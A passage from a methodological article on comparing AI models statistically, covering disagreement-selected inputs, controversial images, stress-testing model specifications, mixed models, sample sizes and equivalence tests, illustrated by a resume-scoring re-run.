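| Detecting abnormal chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Detecting toxic comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Detecting tumours, one hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
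| Recognising objects in photographs | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Detecting tumours, another hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Recognising objects in sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the unfamiliar images but −0.60 over the selected 77%. This is possible because a correlation shows the direction of a trend but not its size. For example, a strong model could be 2 points less accurate than a weak one on 77% of the images and 20 points more accurate on the other 23%, which would make it about 3 points more accurate overall.

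Salaudeen and colleagues tested the selected subsets on models that were not used to select them, which guards against fitting the quirks of particular models. The reversal also appeared, though more weakly, when the two groups of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so image difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

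But the researchers did not test the reversal on new images. To do so, they would need to recognise which new images belong in the subset, and the available descriptions are too weak for this. For example, the X-ray records listed a group of lung-lining conditions for 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the unfamiliar ones. A doctor could not use that difference to predict whether a better model would do worse on the next patient.

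The result may also be limited to classifiers trained for one task. When the researchers tested general vision-language models without training them on these datasets, the correlations on the selected subsets were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this doesn't show that the general models are robust, because both kinds of data may have been unfamiliar to them, or both familiar. The preprint says the usual positive correlation is "often" an artifact of pooling different examples, but the published abstract says only that it "can be", which fits the evidence better.

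### Images made to divide models

Researchers can create inputs on which models disagree instead of searching a dataset for them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) generated images on which two models gave confident but conflicting answers. They wanted to know which of several vision models most resembles human sight, and ordinary images hardly help because good models agree on nearly all of them. Their method built on earlier work that altered an image to change one model's response while holding another's fixed.

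To make model A see a 7 and model B see a 3, for instance, the program starts with random visual noise and calculates

$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if A sees a 7 and no 3, while B sees a 3 and no 7. If the four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, the score is 0.80. The program changes the pixels a little at a time in whatever direction raises the score, and the researchers counted an image as controversial if it reached at least 0.75.

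A person's answer about the finished image can't match both models' answers, so every clear human answer is evidence against at least one model. Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 such images, 20 for each pair of nine digit-reading models, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The participants rated how likely each digit was to be present. Across all 820 images, a model that learns what each digit looks like, rather than only how to tell digits apart, best predicted their ratings.

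On the ordinary digits alone, however, models that learn only to tell digits apart predicted the ratings better. In a second experiment, with small photographs of animals and vehicles, the model that did best over all the images was also not the best on the ordinary ones. Controversial images made up 88% of each experiment's images, so they largely determined the overall winner. The overall ranking is useful for learning how the models work, but someone who needs to read ordinary handwriting might choose a different model.

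Artificial images may also expose differences that would never arise in use. Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, therefore used 1,355 vision models to search existing photographs for the 1,000 images on which the models agreed least. Models at every level of accuracy agreed less on these images than on the full set. This is partly because the researchers chose the images for low agreement among the same models. But the search does show that ordinary datasets contain images that models disagree on, so researchers don't have to create them.

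### Requests that force a choice between values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to chatbots in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They wanted to find requests for which the rules in developers' specifications, which describe how a model should behave, conflict or give too little guidance. They reasoned that models would disagree most where the guidance was unclear.

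The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote neutral requests that set the two values in a pair against each other, along with versions of each request in which the user clearly favours one value. In one example, which sets obedience to the task against the good of the business, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, from which they identified a varied subset of 300,000.

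Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible responses, from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6). The researchers had a model match each answer to this scale, once for each of the two values. They then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' ratings for each value, and the larger of the two is the disagreement score.

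The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5. If six models have a rating of 5 and six have a rating of 2, the standard deviation is 1.5. But eleven ratings of 6 and one of 0 give 1.66, so one model that differs from the rest can be enough to exceed the threshold.

Of the 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. The 220,000 figure is less striking because twelve models form 66 pairs. If each model independently gave an unusual answer to one request in ten, 72% of the requests would have at least one unusual answer, about the same as the 73% that divided at least one pair in the study. The researchers don't mention sending any model the same request more than once, so some of the differences may be noise in the response or the rating. The 70,000 are better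 evidence of lasting differences, although noise could also push a request over that threshold.

Choosing requests on which models disagreed helped find problems. Three models judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five answers failed or were unclear for 1.1% of requests in a random sample of the generated requests, compared with 5.1% of those that strongly divided the OpenAI models. Some of these divisive requests exposed contradictions in the specification, such as between a rule to assume good intentions and a rule to withhold dangerous information.

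The same samples show how much selecting divisive requests can exaggerate a problem. At least one of the five answers failed or was unclear for 82.1% of the divisive requests, compared with 23.9% of the random sample. Even the random sample contains only requests written to create a conflict between values. Those values came from real conversations, but the researchers paired them at random, so the sample doesn't reflect how often users raise each conflict.

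The study also doesn't report whether the models had similar average ratings. It is good evidence that models respond differently to hard requests, but it doesn't show that equal averages hid those differences.

### Correcting for the choice of inputs

To estimate how often models disagree in actual use, an evaluator who has selected inputs on which the models disagree has to measure the disagreement again on new inputs of that kind, then adjust for how often such inputs occur.

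An evaluator writes 1,000 difficult requests, sends each one once to two models, and keeps the 100 that one model fulfils and the other refuses. For 50 of these, the same model would be the one to refuse every time. The other 50 are borderline requests that each model refuses half the time, and the two calls happened to come out differently.

The models disagree on 100% of the selected requests because the evaluator chose requests on which they disagreed. With new calls, they still disagree on the 50 lasting cases but on only about 25 of the 50 borderline ones, so the rate falls to 75%. Making new calls resembles the split of calls that reduced GPT-5.5's drop from 20.6 to 12.0 points. It removes the effect of luck in the original calls, but the requests are still a hand-picked set.

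The evaluator then reads the 100 requests and finds that 60 ask for one-sided persuasion, such as a sales pitch with no caveats. To test whether such requests make the models disagree, the evaluator writes 500 new ones and keeps them all, regardless of how the models respond. The models disagree on 150, or 30%.

Finally, the evaluator checks a random sample of what users actually send. Requests for one-sided persuasion make up 1% of it, and the models disagree on 0.5% of everything else. The overall rate is

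$$0.01 \times 30\% + 0.99 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.8\%$$

| What the evaluator measures | Models disagree |
|---|---|
| Selected requests, original calls | 100% |
| Selected requests, new calls | 75% |
| New requests for one-sided persuasion | 30% |
| All requests in actual use | 0.8% |

The 0.8% figure is the one to use for estimating how often users would notice a change of model. Selection was still worthwhile because it revealed that requests for one-sided persuasion, which make up 1% of all requests, cause 38% of the disagreements. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about three such disagreements, too few to reveal a pattern.

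The weights depend on who uses the model. Requests for one-sided persuasion might be common at an advertising agency but very rare at a hospital. Ordinary benchmarks need weights too, even if nobody chose their questions to reveal differences between models. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that a plain average treats the questions as a random sample of real use, which they generally are not. They found that models tend to succeed or fail together on related questions, and that accounting for this can change model rankings on major benchmarks.

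## How to design and analyse a comparison of models

An evaluator can avoid both false convergence and false difference, but most of the work comes before the first call to a model. The example in this section is a re-run of Varshney and Ganuthula's test, in which Claude, GPT and Gemini score resumes for a product manager's job. The calculations use the same invented standard deviations as before: 15 points for the input effect, 4 for the model-by-input interaction and 3 for call-to-call noise.

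### Deciding what to compare

The right measure depends on the decision. The gap between averages is the one for predicting the recruiters' workload, the shortlist overlap is the one for choosing whom to interview, and the gap on each resume is the one for deciding whether to replace a model in a running system.

The evaluator also has to say which resumes the answer should cover. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

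Suppose the three models score each of 60 resumes three times, and two of the models end up 1.2 points apart. If only those 60 candidates matter, then noise is the only source of error, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the gap is 3.8 standard errors. If the 60 stand for all future applicants, the interaction between model and resume also counts as error. The standard error rises to 0.8 points, and the same gap is only 1.5 standard errors.

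For the re-run, the evaluator could draw 60 resumes at random from everyone who applied for such jobs in the past year. The evaluator writes down this sampling plan in advance, along with how large a gap would matter and which types of resume to examine separately.

### Collecting the scores

Every model scores every resume three times, and each call opens a new chat containing one resume. That makes 540 calls for each version of the job description. The original test had a serious weakness because one candidate's score could influence the next, and separate chats prevent this.

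Asking for a score on each resume also avoids the order effects that can arise when a model chooses between two candidates. Roy and colleagues found that the order of the two resumes significantly changed which one a model chose. In Anand's experiment, where models judged pairs of answers, an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second.

The evaluator should record the exact model version and run the calls in random order, so that a change in the service halfway through doesn't affect only one model. Anand also recorded an identifier for every response, which exposed the stored duplicate answers. Some models returned empty replies because the length limit left no room for their reasoning, which was harder to notice.

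As a control, Anand collected extra sets of answers from twelve systems under identical settings and treated the sets as if they came from different systems. The true difference between such sets is zero, so any statistically significant difference is a false alarm. In the re-run, a second set of 180 calls to GPT would serve the same purpose.

Using more resumes cannot average out the effect of the prompt's wording. If a particular wording shifts all of each model's scores by a separate amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points, then testing with one wording adds an error of 2.8 points to the gap between two models. Using four wordings would halve that error.

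Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to choose how many wordings to use. The evaluator runs a cheap model on 100 rewordings, then finds the smallest number whose results usually come within one percentage point of the results for all 100. In their experiments, the number that a small Llama model needed was also enough for a larger one. But both models came from the same family, and the number needed varied between models and between tests.

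Wording does not always matter much. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A small trial would show whether wording matters in a given comparison. The re-run could use a different wording for each of the three calls without adding any calls, but the measured noise would then include any effect of the wording on a model's response to a particular resume.

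Each of the 60 resumes can also serve as a single-input test, so the re-run can repeat the original comparison between one resume and many. Even if the three models had equal averages over all possible resumes, the highest and lowest would typically be about 7 points apart on a single resume and 1 point apart when averaged over the 60 tested. So a gap that shrinks when the resumes vary is not, by itself, evidence that the variety has hidden a general difference between the models.

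### Fitting a mixed model

A mixed model estimates the gaps between the AI models and the sources of variation together. For the re-run it is the earlier breakdown of a score, with a distribution attached to each random part:

$$X_{mir} = \mu + a_m + b_i + c_{mi} + e_{mir}$$

$$b_i \sim N(0, B), \qquad c_{mi} \sim N(0, C), \qquad e_{mir} \sim N(0, E)$$

The second line means that the input effects, interactions and noise each follow a normal curve centred on zero, with variances $B$, $C$ and $E$.

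Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random because the results should hold for others like them. The models are fixed because people choose them deliberately and want to know about those specific models. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula is `score ~ model + (1 | resume) + (1 | resume:model)`. The two bracketed terms produce $B$ and $C$, and the remainder is $E$.

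The evaluator can check the estimates of $C$ and $E$ by hand. The average variance among the three calls for the same model and resume estimates $E$, say 9. The evaluator then averages the calls, subtracts one model's average from another's for each resume, and finds the variance of those differences, say 38. This should equal $2(C + E/3)$, so the estimate of $C$ is 38/2 − 9/3, or 16. Repeating this for each pair of models also tests the assumption that $C$ and $E$ are the same for all three.

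The pattern to look for is a large $C$ with a small gap between averages. In both of the invented results below, the averages are 1 point apart. The last two rows describe lasting scores, with the noise removed.

| | Small interaction | Large interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the models' averages | 1 point | 1 point |
| Standard deviation of the interaction | 2 points | 12 points |
| Resumes on which the models differ by more than 10 points | 0.1% | 56% |
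| Overlap if each model shortlists its top half | 94% | 71% |

Given the results in the left column, an employer could choose between the models on price, but given those in the right column, the choice of model would change more than a quarter of the shortlist.

NIST found a similar contrast between two reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged about 83% on both, but their results varied more from question to question on a task about simple tables, and more between attempts at the same question on a task about logical validity. NIST's mixed models also gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. One of these, that scores follow a normal curve, would fail in the re-run if many resumes scored close to 100.

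### Using the variances to plan a test

In 1972, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalisability theory, which uses these variances to plan better tests. Stanford AIMS Lab describes its two stages. A generalisability study, or G-study, estimates how much each source of variation contributes, and a decision study, or D-study, then predicts how precise other designs would be. The coefficients $G$ and $\Phi$ that Tang and colleagues calculated for their creative tasks come from this theory.

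In the re-run, a pilot with 20 resumes could serve as the G-study. If it produced the variances above, we could use a D-study to predict the standard error of the gap between two models for each of the following designs, all of which use 180 calls per model.

| Resumes | Calls per resume | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 180 | 5.7 |

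As before, new resumes help more than repeated calls. Messing found the same with real data from MMLU, where spending the budget on three calls per question gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding new questions first, then new wordings once the questions ran out.

Repeats are still necessary, because without them nobody can separate $C$ from $E$. An evaluator with plenty of resumes could make three calls on 20 of them and one on the rest. Three calls on all of them makes sense when resumes are scarce or expensive to prepare. If a resume costs as much to prepare as $k$ calls and there are $M$ models, the most economical number of calls is

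$$r = \sqrt{\frac{k}{M} \cdot \frac{E}{C}}$$

With three models and the variances above, three calls per resume would be ideal if adding each resume cost as much as 48 calls. That is plausible if someone has to find the resume, anonymise it and have an expert check it.

For a comparison of three named models, the standard error of each gap between models is more useful to report than $G$. $G$ depends on how much the models differ from one another, which is hard to estimate from only three. Even with 42 systems, the uncertainty in Anand's estimate of the variance between systems exceeded 100% of the estimate, compared with about 7% for the smallest detectable difference.

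### The hierarchical Bayesian approach

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, offers another way to fit such models, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the test, and combines it with the scores to give an updated distribution, called the posterior. A hierarchical analysis also estimates how much related groups, such as several tests of coding, tend to differ.

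This leads to partial pooling, in which groups with little data borrow information from the others. Suppose six resumes in the re-run have career breaks, and GPT scores them 12 points lower than Claude on average, compared with 2 points lower across all types of resume. If the true gap varies between types with a standard deviation of 4 points, the pooled estimate for career breaks is

$$2 + \frac{16}{16 + 38/6}\,(12 - 2) = 9.2$$

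Here 16 is the variance between types and 38/6 is the sampling variance for six resumes with three calls each. With only two such resumes, the estimate would fall to 6.6. Partial pooling therefore moderates the extreme results that small subgroups tend to produce.

Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding tests and two reading tests. On DS-1000, one of the coding tests, the accuracy intervals were 47–53% for GPT-4o and 34–40% for Claude. Ordinary t-tests showed the same differences, as expected with hundreds or thousands of questions per test. The approach should help more when data are scarce, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

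Arawjo (2026) is stricter in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not produce statistics for fewer than 15 inputs, a cutoff loosely based on simulations, so it would not have analysed the original test's ten resumes. For samples under 100, Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed scores to estimate their uncertainty, because they are often badly calibrated. Both positions are reasonable. Partial pooling can make estimates for a small group usable when the group belongs to a larger dataset, but an evaluator who has only ten resumes can supplement them only with the prior.

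The statistical model that *HiBayES* used for GPT-4o and Claude didn't include an effect for each question, so it didn't pair the two models' answers to the same question. A later example in the paper, with 165 tasks, did include an effect for each task. The re-run would need an effect for each resume, plus the interaction.

The other problem is that Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Under this rule, a model whose average lies between 55 and 65 is equivalent to one whose average lies between 40 and 80, even though the two could be 20 points apart. It would be better to use the posterior to calculate the probability that the gap is smaller than a stated margin. For example, if the posterior for the gap centres on 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.8, the probability that the gap is within 3 points is 99%.

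The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software is a free Python package for fitting these models to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing tool.

### How many resumes are enough

For a paired comparison with one call per resume, the difference between two models' scores has a variance of $2(C + E)$, or 50. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $d$ points at the usual 5% level, the evaluator needs

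$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 50}{d^2}$$

resumes. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a gap must reach to be significant, and the extra 0.84 gives the 80% chance of reaching it. For a gap of 5 points, $n$ is 16. (The t-test's allowance for estimating the variance from so few resumes raises this to 18.) If each model scored different resumes, the variance would be 500 instead of 50, and each model would need 157.

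These numbers depend heavily on the interaction, which may be larger than 4 points. On the copied resume in the original test, the gap between the highest and lowest model averaged 12.3 points over three contexts. Three models with no general differences would typically produce that gap if the interaction had a standard deviation of about 7 points. The table shows how many resumes are needed in each case for an 80% chance of success, with one call per resume.

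| Aim | Interaction of 4 points | Interaction of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point gap, same resumes for both models | 16 | 37 |
| Detect a 5-point gap, different resumes for each model | 157 per model | 178 per model |
| Show that the gap is under 3 points, if it is really 0 | 48 | 111 |
| Show that the gap is under 3 points, if it is really 1 | 78 | 180 |
| Show that the gap is under 3 points, if it is really 2 | 310 | 718 |

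### Showing that a gap is small

The last three rows describe an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator assumes that the models differ by at least some margin and looks for evidence against that. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of models shrunk to save computing power, points out that claiming equality this way requires a certain sample size.

The usual way to test whether two models are equivalent is to run two one-sided tests. With a margin of 3 points, one test has the null hypothesis that GPT is at least 3 points harsher than Claude, and the other has the null hypothesis that GPT is at least 3 points more lenient. The models count as equivalent only if both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −3 and +3.

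Suppose the re-run finds a gap of 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.8. The gap is 3.8 points above the lower limit of −3 and 2.2 points below the upper limit of +3, or 4.8 and 2.8 standard errors. Both distances exceed the required 1.67 standard errors, so the averages are equivalent within 3 points. With 60 resumes and three calls each, all three pairs of models would pass the test about 90% of the time if their true averages were equal and the interaction were 4 points. If the interaction were 7 points, a given pair would pass less than half the time, and the evaluator would need about 100 resumes.

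The original result comes nowhere near passing an equivalence test. With no company named, Claude gave the varied resumes an average score of 66.6, and GPT gave them 64.3. Even if all the scores were independent, the 90% interval for that gap would run from about −6 to +11 points. The data used to claim convergence were therefore compatible with Claude being 10 points more lenient than GPT.

Choosing the margin is the hardest part. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) also uses 3 points out of 100, partly because that is about a fifth of the standard deviation of its scores. It gives results for margins of 5 and 7 too. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points to compare eight top-scoring models, because the next group was 30 to 48 points behind. Neither reason shows whether a difference of that size would matter to someone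 using the models.

An employer can set the equivalence margin, the largest difference between models it would accept, by considering how a difference would affect applicants. If the shortlist cutoff is near the average score, a model that is 3 points harsher than another would shortlist about 42% of applicants instead of 50%. An employer who finds that unacceptable needs a margin smaller than 3 points, but halving the margin quadruples the number of resumes needed for the comparison. The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the scores, since almost any two models are equivalent within a wide enough margin.

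A gap can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether models solve puzzles equally well in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models that performed above the lowest level passed the equivalence test, but four of them also showed a significant difference between the languages, of up to 4.8 points. In such cases, the size of the gap is more informative than the result of either test.

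### Reporting what lies beneath the average

Beside the averages, the evaluator should publish a histogram of the 60 gaps, which can reveal cancellation or dilution, and the limits of agreement.

Shortlist overlap needs a benchmark, because noise alone prevents perfect overlap. In the worked example, top-half shortlists from two sets of three calls to the same model would share about 95% of their names, while those from two different models would share about 87%. The second set of calls to GPT provides the same-model benchmark directly. Without it, a reader might think the models' different preferences explain all of the 13% of names that their shortlists don't share.

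Breaking results down by type of resume can reveal a gap between models that looks smaller in the average, but searching through many results also makes it easier to find a gap that is due to chance. Comparing three pairs of models on ten types of resume takes 30 tests. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, there would be a 79% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level.

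Holm's correction, which the *NOLLI* analysis uses, limits this risk. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Arawjo notes that the better-known Bonferroni correction, which would compare every p-value with 0.05/30, is too strict when the comparisons share the same inputs.

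Tests on small subgroups will miss most real differences between models, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. With six career-break resumes and three calls each, the standard error of the gap between two models is 2.5 points, so the test would be likely to detect only a gap of about 7 points or more. If career breaks matter to the employer, the evaluator should include more of these resumes, then weight them in the overall average by their share of real applications. If a type of resume looks interesting only after the scores are in, the evaluator should test it again on new resumes.

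### Adding inputs chosen to separate the models

A random sample may contain few resumes on which the models disagree strongly, so it helps to add a second set designed to make them disagree. For the re-run, the evaluator could base this set on the models' stated marking schemes, since GPT's rewarded internships and Claude's rewarded product analysis. The evaluator could take 20 resumes that have both and make two versions of each, one without the internships and one without the analysis. If the models score the way their schemes describe, removing the internships should lower a candidate's score more with GPT than with Claude.

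The edits must change only what they are meant to change. Chen and Xiao, who wanted to alter style but not substance, accepted a rewritten resume only if it kept the required facts, added no relevant skills and did not reveal the candidate's intended level. They also kept the rewriting independent of the scoring models. Roy and colleagues had 15 specialists review the job descriptions and pairs of resumes to confirm which candidate should rank higher.

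Anand selected the items on which systems' scores varied most, using a model that took no part in the final scoring to mark the candidate items. In a small pilot with 15 systems, this raised the variance between systems from 0.003 to 0.70. The gain in the main study was much smaller. Differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance on the selected items, compared with 19.2% on Arena-Hard, an existing set of difficult prompts.

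The results for these resumes belong in a separate table, because they would exaggerate how often the models disagree about ordinary applicants.

### Checking claims that models are too alike

An evaluator may instead worry that the models agree more than independent judges would, and so reject the same people. That conclusion depends on the null model, which defines how much agreement to expect from independent judges, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with several null models.

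Suppose GPT and Claude each shortlist half the candidates and reach the same decision on 85% of them. If each model picked its half at random, they would agree on 50%, which leaves 35 points of excess agreement. Now suppose half the candidates are well qualified, and each model shortlists 90% of those and 10% of the rest. If the models decided independently within each group, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, leaving only 3 points of excess agreement.

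A more detailed null model could use the decisions of many models to estimate how easily each candidate gets shortlisted. Three models are too few for this, so the evaluator would have to add others and check whether the result depends on which ones are added. If the excess remains under every null model that a reasonable critic might propose, the case for shared habits is strong. If it depends on one of them, the evaluator should say which.

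### Costs and objections

The full procedure takes far more chats than the original test. Varshney and Ganuthula collected 210 scores, apparently in 21 chats. The re-run needs 540 chats for one version of the job description and 2,160 for all four. A script can run these unattended, so finding enough suitable resumes may be harder than paying for the chats.

Beyond some point, extra model calls add little precision. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, using three judging models and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at 9 times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

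An employer who only wants to know how many applicants will reach the recruiters doesn't need the full procedure. The average is the right target, and neither the interaction nor the probe resumes will change the decision. One call per resume for each model, a paired comparison and an equivalence test are enough, which means 144 calls for 48 resumes and three models. The employer would need more than this if a rejected candidate asked whether another model would have decided differently.

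Using more measures can also give an evaluator more ways to find a preferred result. Someone selling a model could report the average, the overlap or one subgroup, whichever looked best. Readers can check for this if the evaluator writes down the plan before running the models and publishes every score afterwards. With every score, readers could also run a paired analysis, which they can't do from averages alone.

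The table matches each misleading result to the check that would expose it.

| Misleading result | Check |
|---|---|
| A large gap on one resume looks like a general difference | Test many resumes and treat them as a random sample |
| A non-significant gap looks like equality | Run an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance |
| Differences between resumes drown a real gap | Give every model the same resumes and pair the scores |
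| Opposite preferences cancel in the average | Estimate the interaction and plot the gap for every resume |
| A gap on one type of resume disappears in the average | Report results for types chosen in advance |
| One harsh chat looks like a harsh model | Open a new chat for every call |
| Noise looks like a lasting disagreement | Repeat the calls and compare a model with itself |
| Stored answers make the noise look like zero | Check the identifier of every response |
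| A varied pool produces a high correlation | Report the limits of agreement and use the pool that the model will actually screen |
| One subgroup out of many looks striking | Correct for the number of tests, then retest on new resumes |
| Hand-picked resumes make disagreement look common | Report them separately from a random sample |
| Shared difficulty looks like shared habits | Repeat the analysis under several null models |
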